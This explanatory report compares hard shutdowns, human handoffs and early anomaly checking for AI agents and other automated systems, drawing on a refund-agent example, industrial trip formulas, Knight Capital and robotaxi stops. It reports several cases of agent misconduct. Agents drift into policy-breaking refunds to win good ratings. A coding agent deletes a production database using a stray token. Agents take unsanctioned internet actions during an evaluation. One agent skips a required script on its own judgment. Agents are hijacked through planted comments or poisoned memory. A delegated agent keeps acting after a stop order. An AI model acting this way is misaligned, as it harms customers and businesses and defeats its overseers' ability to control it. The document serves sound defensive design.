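# Choosing between hard shutdown, human handoff and early anomaly checking when an automated AI process goes wrong

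## The three responses and the terms they rest on

Driverless cars, autopilots, trading programs and AI agents all act without a person approving each step, so their designers have to decide in advance what happens when they go wrong. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in several steps and change things outside itself, for example by editing a record or moving money. Designers can choose from three broad responses. A hard shutdown halts the process without relying on it to stop itself, and the halt lasts until someone authorises a restart. A human handoff transfers control, or a pending decision, from the automated process to a person. Early anomaly checking continuously compares the process's behaviour with what its operators expect, to find deviations before they do serious harm. It is often combined with remediation, a prepared corrective action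 that follows an alarm and leaves the process, or its essential function, running.

### A refund agent that goes wrong

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refund requests. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated such a support desk to test how well automated reviewers spot faults in an agent's work. Its written procedure, which fairly represents the job, tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount, pass ineligible cases to a person, and claim nothing in the reply that the records do not support. The simulated payment tool enforces none of these steps. It pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, and Mohammadi designed it that way because real payment interfaces do the same.

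Suppose now that the shop's agent, after months of good work, starts approving refunds that the policy forbids.

In a hard shutdown, the shop's engineers, or an automatic trigger they set up, cut the agent off from the payment system. This immediately stops all refunds, including correct ones. It doesn't recover money already sent, and if the agent was partway through a case, a payment may have gone out with no record of it. According to DigitalToday, AI operations experts told CNBC that stopping such a system means halting several workflows at the same time. If refunds jumped only because customers were returning holiday presents, the shutdown was a spurious trip, which is a shutdown triggered when nothing dangerous was happening.

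A handoff can cover the whole queue or a single decision. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a trial in which a support agent that could refund up to $500 had a customer on an $899 monthly plan and opened a ticket for a billing administrator to deal with the rest. The takeover time is the time between a request for a person to take control and that person's first effective action. While a single refund waits in a ticket, no money moves, but the customer waits longer for an answer. If the alert concerns the agent as a whole and the agent keeps working while the administrator reads it, wrong refunds continue for the full takeover time.

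Early anomaly checking could examine each refund before payment or the pattern of refunds over a day. *LedgerAgent* (2026) contains a small example of the first kind, from a public set of simulated retail tasks. A customer wanted to return a $989.70 tablet, and the shop's policy allowed a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. When the agent made a request that broke this policy, a gate between the agent and the order system rejected it and returned the reason. The agent then changed the request and completed the task without a shutdown or a human handoff.

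When the wrong refund has already gone through, remediation takes one of two forms. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state. Engineers can restore the agent's memory or the order database to how it stood last Tuesday, but this cannot recover a payment that has reached a customer's bank, which is outside the shop's systems. The shop then needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one that cannot be erased. The usual example is a refund after a wrong charge, but here the shop would have to ask for its money back.

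The three responses overlap. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts execution or escalates to a person. By that definition, anomaly checking comes before the other two responses and can trigger either. Once an anomaly is flagged, the choice is whether to stop the process, wait for a person, or carry on with a correction.

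### Safe states, and why some of them keep moving

Each response is meant to leave the system in a safe state, a condition in which the remaining risk is acceptable. The term comes from engineering. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that three automotive safety documents defined it inconsistently, and chose the definition "State in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk." Their main source, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, so by that measure an AI agent that issues refunds is always safe, however much money it loses. Anyone who applies the term to financial losses has to decide first how much loss is acceptable.

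Stolte and colleagues sort systems by how they behave under a fault combination *f*, which is one or more faults present at the same time. Two of their criteria are whether the system can keep a safe state and whether it still provides its specified function. They combine these into a single value, the operability *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is safe and working, 0 if it is safe and not working, and −1 otherwise. For systems that still work, they compare the available performance, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, which is the performance expected of the same system without faults. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to the refund desk.

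| Regime | Operability | Performance | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 | *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | A second payment connection takes over and refunds go out as before |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 | *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | The agent pays small refunds only, and large ones wait for staff |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | no function left | The agent stops paying and stays stopped |
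| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | irrelevant | Wrong refunds keep going out |

Most engineers use the words more loosely. A fail-safe design enters a safe state after a fault, even if the function is lost. Several authors whom Stolte and colleagues review add that the system must stay in that state until something outside it, such as a manual reset, releases it. This requirement also separates a hard shutdown from a pause. A fail-operational design commonly means one that keeps performing the essential function after a fault, though not necessarily at full performance. One definition that Stolte and colleagues quote, from the real-time computing literature, requires only "a minimal level of service". The fail-degraded refund desk is also fail-operational in this wider sense.

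Two of the four regimes are safe states in which the system is still running. The taxonomy's everyday example is the limp-home mode of a combustion engine, which lets a driver finish a trip at reduced speed. A more instructive example is a steer-by-wire system in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the steering with no mechanical backup. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism makes it go slack. Motor A has then failed safe, but whether the car is safe depends on motor B. If B can supply all the steering force the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B supplies less but still enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Without B, nobody could steer the moving car. Whether it is safe for a part to be off therefore depends on the rest of the system. The same is true of the refund agent, which can stop safely if staff can pick up the queue and no payment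 is half finished.

In automated driving, the minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped condition to which the driving system or a user brings a vehicle that cannot complete its trip. A draft of the standard ISO 21448 treated this as the same thing as a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 keeps the two apart. Stolte and colleagues agree with the technical report, because a car can carry out its planned stop perfectly and still end up somewhere the risk is unacceptably high. Their worked example of an automated vehicle assumes that the stopping place is safe, and they say that proving this needs further research.

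Each label also applies only to a particular combination of faults. A refund desk may be fail-operational when a payment connection drops and fail-unsafe when someone loads last year's returns policy. A single uncovered combination invalidates a claim about the system as a whole. Stolte and colleagues also assume that faults are discrete and that the system's specification is sufficient, though they concede that the first assumption may be impractical in complex systems. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, because an agent can misbehave even when every part is working.

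### Four ways a process goes wrong

A **component fault** occurs when part of the system stops working as designed. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes an agent that retries a timed-out refund payment without checking whether the first attempt succeeded, so the customer gets the money twice. Such a fault has a definite start and location, and often a known repair, so engineers can prepare the fix in advance. Here, the fix is to check the status of the first payment before any retry.

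In **gradual drift**, the system's behaviour moves little by little away from what the operators intended, while each part still works. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that stores past cases with their customer ratings, learns to associate refunds with good ratings, and ends up offering refunds that nobody asked for. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, relaying a CNBC report, says that IBM found a customer-service agent approving refunds against policy because they brought good reviews. To test the effect, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In more than 60% of them, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had scored best before, against the interests of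 the user or the company.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked drift over three rounds, with a simulated user who rewarded risky shortcuts and marked down safe but less convenient answers. In tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of unsafe responses rose from 73.5% to 94.0%. The starting figure is so high because the researchers had already put misleading entries into the memory, so the result is evidence that drift can worsen but little evidence of how it begins. Drift would be hard for the shop to detect because each refund can look normal on its own, and the deviation shows only across many cases. Restarting the system with the same memory after a shutdown would also bring the behaviour back, so rolling back the memory is the more relevant correction.

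**Exceeding authority** means pursuing an assigned task by means that nobody granted the agent. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, and anything larger needs an approval from Finance that does not exist. When the customer demands far more, the agent fails if it promises the refund anyway or claims to have passed the request to Finance. Outside customer service, the means can be more drastic. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent that cleared a login problem by deleting a company's production database with an access token from an unrelated file. Such cases involve no broken part to repair, but somebody usually does hold the authority, so a handoff has an obvious recipient. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is weak protection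 if, as ITWeb points out, the payment system lets the agent exceed it.

The agent with the $500 limit kept to the limit and opened the ticket, but in the same conversation it skipped a customer-retention script that its instructions required, because it judged that the script looked like an attacker's work.

In a **hijack**, an attacker steers the process. Another task in the Era benchmark has a ticket with a planted comment in which the customer claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. Xie and colleagues describe slower routes, such as instructions hidden in search results and harmful entries in the agent's memory that an attacker has disguised as past successes. Unlike the other three, a hijack involves an opponent who can adapt. Remediation of the *LedgerAgent* kind is weak here because it returns a reason to the agent and relies on the agent to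 act on it, while the attacker is influencing that same agent. A halt imposed from outside does not rely on the agent. A handoff only partly avoids the problem, since the person who takes over may read the same false comment.

All four kinds of failure can produce the same wrong refund, and some wrong behaviour has no visible effect. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that skips the eligibility check but refunds the correct amount sends the customer the same reply as an agent that followed every step. Operators therefore often learn from an alarm that something is wrong, but not which kind of failure they have.

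### From fault to harm

Whatever the kind of failure, the same five moments decide whether a response comes in time:

1. The fault begins. The agent approves its first forbidden refund.
2. The alarm sounds. A monitor, a colleague in finance or a customer reports it.
3. The response begins. Someone presses the stop button, opens the ticket, or a program starts a correction.
4. The response takes effect. No further wrong refund can leave.
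5. The harm becomes irreversible, or grows past what the shop can accept.

The detection delay runs from the start of the fault to the alarm. The response time runs from the alarm until the response takes effect, and in a handoff the takeover time usually makes up most of it. The time to harm runs from the start of the fault to serious or irreversible damage. A response can prevent that damage only if

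**detection delay + response time < time to harm.**

This condition is only a minimum, because a response can arrive early and still be wrong, as when an administrator approves a bad refund after a glance. The condition is also hard to apply, because two of its terms depend on judgement. With drift, nobody can say exactly when the fault began. The time to harm depends on which harm is meant. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions among an agent's irreversible actions, and for a single refund the time to harm is the few seconds before the payment executes. Hardly anyone can act that fast, so only a check that runs before the payment, or a payment that waits for approval, meets the condition. If the shop can tolerate a few bad refunds and is worried about the total loss, the time to harm may be days. The loss then grows roughly with the rate of wrong refunds multiplied by the sum of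 detection delay and response time, and a slow reviewer may be quick enough.

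## How a hard shutdown works and when it is the right response

A hard shutdown usually takes effect sooner after an alarm than the other two responses, because nobody has to understand the fault first. Refineries and other process plants have used automatic shutdowns for decades, and much of what their engineers know about designing and testing these systems also applies to AI agents.

### An industrial trip, step by step

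Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline in which one part can withstand 139 bar of pressure and the part after it only 48. In normal running, a controller adjusts a valve to keep the pressure down. If that fails, a separate safety system closes the pipe. A system of this kind works as follows:

1. Three sensors measure the pressure. They are separate from any sensor that the controller uses.
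2. The safety system compares each reading with a trip threshold, which is 48 bar in Ye's example.
3. A dedicated computer, the logic solver, counts the votes. It orders a shutdown when at least two of the three sensors show that the pressure has reached the threshold.
4. The actuators cut the flow. Here they are two shutdown valves, one behind the other, and closing either of them is enough.
5. The stop latches, which means that the valves stay shut even after the pressure falls. Without a latch they would reopen as soon as the pressure dropped, and it could climb straight back.
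6. An authorised person finds and removes the cause, then resets the system by hand.

The safety system has to be independent of the controller because the controller may be the source of the danger. If the controller's pressure sensor sticks at 30 bar while the true pressure climbs past 50, the controller leaves its valve open, and a safety system that relied on the same sensor would not trip. The two systems should not share a computer either, because one crash could disable both.

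A loss of power should also stop the process. Compressed air typically holds a shutdown valve open against a spring, so the valve closes if the air supply fails or someone cuts the cable.

### Missed trips and needless trips

A shutdown system can fail to stop a process when there is real danger, or it can stop the process needlessly. Engineers measure the first kind of failure by the probability of failure on demand, which is the average chance that the system will not work when a real danger arises. They measure the second by the spurious trip rate, which is the number of needless shutdowns per year.

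Authorities differ on how seriously to take needless trips. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, reports that IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, treats them as safe failures. OREDA, a reliability database for the oil and gas industry, classes them as critical because they interrupt production. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires designers to estimate the rate of needless trips and take it into account, but gives no method. Ye argues that keeping the rate low improves safety, because operators may bypass a system they no longer trust after too many trips, and every restart is a chance to make a mistake.

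The voting rule determines the balance between the two failings. In the formulas below, *d* is the rate at which a single sensor develops a dangerous fault that stays hidden until the next test, and *s* is the rate at which it wrongly signals danger. *T* is the time between tests, and *R* is the average time to repair a sensor that has signalled wrongly.

| Voting rule | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trip rate |
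|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *dT*/2 | *s* |
| One out of two | (*dT*)²/3 | 2*s* |
| Two out of three | (*dT*)² | 6*s*²*R* |

With one sensor, a hidden fault can begin at any point in the test interval *T*, so it lasts *T*/2 on average. With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trip the system, so protection is lost only if both have failed. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the average probability of this in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. Either sensor can fail first, at a combined rate of 2*d*. It stays failed for *T*/2 on average, during which the other fails at rate *d*. Both then stay failed for *T*/3 on average, and multiplying these terms gives (*dT*)²/3. In a two-out-of-three system, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the remaining two can fail second, so the factor of 2 becomes 6.

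Spurious trips follow the reverse logic. If one vote can trip the system, so can one false signal, and adding a second sensor doubles the rate of spurious trips. If the system needs two votes, a false signal causes a trip only if a second one arrives before staff have repaired the first sensor. Ye derived the formulas for spurious trips from those for missed trips because neither IEC standard provides them.

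The formulas are approximations for rare failures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller versions, which also cover faults the equipment detects itself and the time needed to repair them.

Suppose each sensor develops a hidden dangerous fault once every 50 years (*d* = 0.02) and gives a false signal once every 20 years (*s* = 0.05). Staff test the sensors once a year and repair a sensor within three days of a false signal.

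| Voting rule | Missed trips, independent faults | Needless trips, independent faults | Missed trips, 10% shared faults | Needless trips, 10% shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 dangers | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 100 dangers | 1 in 20 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 900 | 1 in 10 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 8,100 years | 1 in 760 | 1 in 200 years |

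If the sensors fail independently, adding a second one makes missed trips 75 times rarer but needless trips twice as common. Two-out-of-three voting gives up some of that protection against missed trips but almost eliminates needless ones, which is why the trade magazine PTQ (2024) presents it as a way to address both problems.

The independent figures assume that the sensors are identical and fail independently of one another. But real sensors share causes of failure. A technician may calibrate all three wrongly, or frost may block them all. Engineers allow for this with a factor *β*, the share of faults that affect every sensor at once. Ye's formulas then add *βdT*/2 to the missed trips of both voting systems and *βs* to the needless trips of two-out-of-three voting, while the independent part shrinks slightly. When *β* is 10%, shared faults account for most of the missed trips under either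 rule, and adding more sensors of the same kind would help little.

The choice between the two rules then depends on costs. If a dangerous rise in pressure occurs once in ten years and every missed trip causes an accident, changing from two-out-of-three to one-out-of-two voting prevents one accident in about 46,000 years but adds almost one needless shutdown per decade. The change pays only if an accident costs more than about 4,400 times as much as a needless shutdown. For a plant with one sensor, adding a second under one-out-of-two voting breaks even at a ratio of about 56. These figures cover only the sensors. Ye's pipeline has only one logic solver, and no voting rule would protect against its failure.

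### What has to stop besides the agent

A hard shutdown of an AI agent may require several steps. On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its advice that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" and stop an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that, besides stopping the agent's own process, operators may need to quickly restrict its network access and disconnect it from the infrastructure that runs its model.

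A hard shutdown cuts an agent off in several places because each cut stops a different part of its work. A program called a harness passes information to the model, receives the model's decisions and carries them out through tools. Cutting the link to the model stops new decisions from reaching the harness, and cutting the network stops decisions that have already arrived from reaching other systems. Neither cut stops work that the agent has already handed over.

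| What can outlast the agent's process | How the activity continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent restarts with the same access | Revoking its keys and closing its open sessions |
| Queued jobs | A scheduler runs them later | Freezing or emptying the queue |
| Sub-agents | They run as separate processes | Stopping them too, and cancelling their access |
| Network access | A leftover process can still reach other systems | Blocking connections from outside the agent |
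| Instructions already sent | The receiving system carries them out | Asking that system to cancel them, if it still can |

A hard shutdown must not depend on the agent obeying it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools.

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes such a shutdown in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. When an anomaly passes a set severity, an automatic procedure first saves a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations. It then attaches a rule that denies every request to the agent's role, the identity under which the agent uses AWS. Finally, it notifies the other workflows that depend on the agent so they can switch to a fallback. More than one person should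 have to approve restoring the agent. These steps include the main elements of an industrial trip, with the denial rule as the valve and the joint approval as the authorised restart. AWS warns against stopping the process while leaving its credentials valid.

AWS's order of steps suits an investigation better than an emergency. The agent keeps its access while the copy is being saved, and AWS promises isolation "within minutes" but gives no measurements. An agent that sends one wrong payment per second would send 300 in five minutes. Where harm grows that quickly, it makes more sense to cut access before saving the evidence, even if some is lost. The denial rule also covers only requests to AWS, so if the agent holds a key to an outside payment company, someone has to revoke it separately.

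Credentials that expire give some protection even when nobody reacts, because access ends unless something renews it. A cybersecurity specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends them so that agents do not run indefinitely. But an agent with a one-hour credential can still do damage for an hour, and the agent must not control the renewal. The NCSC recommends the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests a proxy that adds the credential to each request without showing it to the agent, which gives operators a single place to cut off access.

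Faults in the monitoring can also justify a shutdown. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of highly capable agents. The agencies recommend shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Some industrial systems likewise trip when they detect a dangerous fault in their own equipment. This causes more needless trips, and Ye's formulas then have to include those detected faults along with the false signals.

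National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also advise pausing similar agents. Ten agents that run the same model with the same instructions may all have the same weakness, even if it has appeared in only one.

A hard shutdown doesn't help if nobody knows who may order it. In earlier guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks organisations to settle this before deployment. IT Brew raises the difficult case of an agent built into purchased software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might have the authority.

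Published response times for real agent shutdowns are scarce. One comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm outside the test, so an hour was evidently fast enough, although a payment system would need a much faster shutdown.

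### Payments and other actions already under way

An agent pays a customer by sending an instruction to a payment system, which records it and executes it on its own schedule. Once the instruction is sent, halting the agent doesn't cancel the payment, and only the payment system can show the payment's status. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, the business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete, or still possible to stop.

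A shop that halts its refund agent therefore needs a list of the agent's recent instructions as well as a way to cut it off. The copy of pending operations in AWS's procedure can be a starting point for that list. The shop can also hold the agent's refunds in its own queue for, say, ten minutes before passing them on, so that a stop can freeze any still in the queue. This would briefly delay every legitimate refund.

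Some actions have no cancellation window. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period. In doing so, it removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Stopping the assistant a second later would not have put the customer back on the list, and someone at the gym would have had to do that.

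### Testing the stop

A stand-down drill tests whether an order to stop ends an agent's access and activity. Homeland Security News Wire recommends that any organisation considering agents run the drill before giving them access to its systems, and says that agents that work as a team must be tested as a team.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a shutdown test for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. The testers then check independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the agent's delegated tasks ended, and the logs recorded what happened. A green light on a dashboard does not count as evidence. Eurasia Review gives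 a hypothetical example of how such a signal could mislead. A military logistics system acknowledges an order to stop redirecting shipments, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

A useful drill also measures the time between the shutdown order and the agent's last effective action. This interval is most of the response time for a hard shutdown, and the operator can compare it with the time to harm. These proposals come from opinion pieces without published results, so how often real agents would pass is unknown.

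The voting formulas help determine how often to repeat the drill. A stop mechanism can develop a fault that nobody notices until someone tries to use it, such as a new payment key that the shutdown script does not cover. With a single mechanism, the chance that it is out of order is roughly *dT*/2, so testing quarterly, as AWS recommends, instead of yearly would cut that chance to a quarter. In software, though, hidden faults tend to arrive with changes rather than at random, which is a reason to also repeat the drill after every significant change.

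### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US brokerage Knight Capital had no working way to stop its automated trading when it went wrong. Its software sent orders to the market without a person approving each one, though it was not an AI agent. The account below comes mainly from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

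Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that ran the program, and Knight did not require anyone else to check the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and had not retested the function after the move.

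When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders without limit. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had to buy back about $3.15 billion of others it had sold. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that this pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

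Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted in that time, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

A second warning came when the market opened and senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen raised no alarms and did not show the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic shutdown set at $2 million would have triggered almost immediately. A limit that tight might also have caused needless shutdowns on ordinary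 days, since the account held positions from several sources. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, which stopped when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, so its technology staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This returned those servers to a faulty earlier state and activated Power Peg on them too. A hard shutdown would not have required a correct diagnosis. Each minute saved would have left Knight with fewer positions to unwind, although the trades already made would have remained.

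The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident, so the lack of shutdown guidance was only the last of several gaps. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule governing brokers' access to markets.

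### When to choose a hard shutdown

A hard shutdown is easiest to justify when harm grows faster than people can diagnose the cause. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so ten minutes of investigation cost it about $100 million. An interruption would have had to be very expensive to outweigh that. If an agent mislabels a few support tickets per hour, people have plenty of time to look into the cause while it keeps working.

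The risk of large or irreversible harm can justify a hard shutdown even when the evidence of a fault is weak. If an agent with access to a company's only copy of its records starts deleting files, the company cannot wait to find out whether the deletions were intended. When staff can easily reverse the damage, they can tolerate more unnecessary shutdowns and more missed faults.

The system must also be safe when stopped. A closed pipeline can usually stay shut for hours, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway can cause an accident even if the shutdown works perfectly.

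Finally, a shutdown is the better choice when nobody can trust the process or explain what it is doing. If engineers know that one payment connection is dropping its replies, they can repair that connection and leave everything else running. After a hijack, or when the cause is unknown, they can't make such a narrow repair, and rolling back to an unverified state may also fail. For the restart, the US agencies advise operators to rebuild from verified versions of the model and its software, then replay the incident to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught it, according to National Law Review.

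Often only part of a system meets these conditions, and operators can then stop just that part. IT Brew reports advice to divide agents into small groups with their own identities, so that operators can revoke one group's access without affecting the others. The shop could remove its agent's permission to make payments while still letting it look up orders and answer questions. That works if the fault is confined to payments. If an attacker controls the agent, it could still mislead customers or leak their records, so the shop would have to shut down the whole agent.

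## When stopping is itself dangerous

A hard shutdown makes sense only if the system does less harm switched off than it was doing while running. Switching it off may do more harm for four common reasons.

Stopping a process can be dangerous if the process was controlling a hazard. For example, a pump that infuses a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure is dangerous if it runs too fast, but if it stops, the patient's blood pressure can fall within minutes.

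A stopped system may become an obstacle. If a driverless car halts in a traffic lane, other vehicles can hit it or get stuck behind it.

A stop can also interrupt an operation halfway through. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts to a new billing system. It creates each account in the new system and then deletes the old one. If someone stops it between those two steps, one customer has two accounts and may get two bills. If the steps were in the opposite order, the customer would have no account. Engineers can group the steps so that a database carries out all of them or none. They can also have the agent record each step before taking it, so that whoever restarts the work knows what to finish or undo. Grouping is much harder when the two systems belong to different companies, because no single database controls both.

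Finally, many people may depend on the same service, so stopping it interrupts all of them at once, including those for whom it was working correctly.

### Where a driverless car can stop

Automated driving shows most clearly how a stopped system can become an obstacle, because a car always has to stop somewhere. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) is an international standard for the manoeuvre that brings a car to its minimal risk condition. The manoeuvre should achieve the safest stop available, which is often not the quickest, and it may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system can't return to normal operation by itself.

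Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk remaining in a "minimal risk condition" need not be the lowest possible. Definitions also differ over which harms count. ISO's definition mentions only crashes, while BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body, refers to "a collision or other loss". Under ISO's definition, a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything has still reached a minimal risk condition.

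Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, identifies a further ambiguity. The definition does not settle whether the condition is the best stop that this particular driving system can manage or the best that a properly working one should manage. He proposes a separate term for each:

- The attainable condition depends on every constraint, including faults in the driving system itself.
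- The expected condition depends only on the road and the rest of the vehicle.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may also be the best the system can do. But the car can still move and the shoulder is free, so the system is expected to stop on the shoulder, and stopping in the lane counts as a failure.

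The distinction matters for the industry's scale of automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without help. Smith argues that if that condition means whatever stop the system can achieve, any system that reliably stops somewhere qualifies as level 4, and level 3 becomes meaningless. He concedes that his own proposal requires separating the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which is hard because some parts, such as a brake actuator, could belong to either.

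Smith had also called for a hierarchy of stopping places, ranging from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park or a hospital's emergency entrance. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) has a simpler one with two ranks. A car should leave the traffic lanes and park if it can still steer, brake, drive and detect objects well enough, and should make a controlled stop in its path if it can't. The consortium didn't specify when a car should give up on parking and stop in its path.

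A ranking of places is not enough to show that a stop is acceptable. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, take three things into account: how often cars carry out the manoeuvre, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly somebody resolves it. In the simplest model these multiply:

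**expected harm per year = stops per year × harm per hour stopped × hours per stop.**

Suppose a fleet of cars makes 200 stops a year in live lanes, each lasting half an hour, and each hour stopped there carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash. The fleet can expect one such crash every ten years. If the hourly risk on the shoulder is a tenth of that, a car can stand there for five hours for the same risk as half an hour in the lane. Whether a stopping place is acceptable therefore depends partly on how quickly the company clears its cars.

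Kröger and Brettin focus mainly on what happens after the car has stopped. They collected nearly 30 reasons for a stop, from a failed power supply to flash ice, and worked through five of them as trees of yes-or-no questions in two sessions with at most eight participants. Their risk comparisons are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why the decision is hard. A car that has broken down in a motorway lane should usually try to reach the shoulder. On the way, it could lose its link to the remote operator, swerve into a faster lane, or surprise drivers who expected it to stay put. A car on the shoulder may be safer waiting there even after the fault has cleared, because rejoining fast traffic is risky.

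Leaving a stopped car where it is and moving it may both be unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest that the manufacturer should prevent this by not letting the car drive where a stop would leave the operator no acceptable option, even if the car is able to drive there. This might rule out a long tunnel without a hard shoulder.

### Blocked streets and emergency services

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected cases from news reports, San Francisco city filings and a California legislative hearing. They assigned each of the 11 entries in their table to one or more of three parts of the driving software: perception, which detects and identifies the vehicle's surroundings; planning, which chooses a path; and control, which carries it out. Seven entries have two labels, so the taxonomy often doesn't identify a single part for engineers to fix.

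In seven of the 11 entries, a vehicle that had stopped or hesitated obstructed other people. San Francisco's transport agency complained of repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the city's North Beach district and blocked narrow streets. In Austin, Texas, several robotaxis pulled over in severe weather, as their safety procedure required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In March 2026, a robotaxi in Austin stopped in the road near a mass shooting and obstructed an ambulance service vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away manually. In one entry, a delivery robot held up a fire engine.

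Despite the paper's title, the other four entries involve vehicles that moved when they should not have. One drove away from police officers during a traffic stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines.

The collection shows that such failures occur but not how often. Five of the entries come from the same hearing, some describe a pattern of complaints rather than a single event, and Tandon and colleagues call the table a small sample. They blame part of the problem on companies and public bodies keeping separate and inconsistent records. They also left out the many stops that caused no trouble, which nobody would report to a newspaper.

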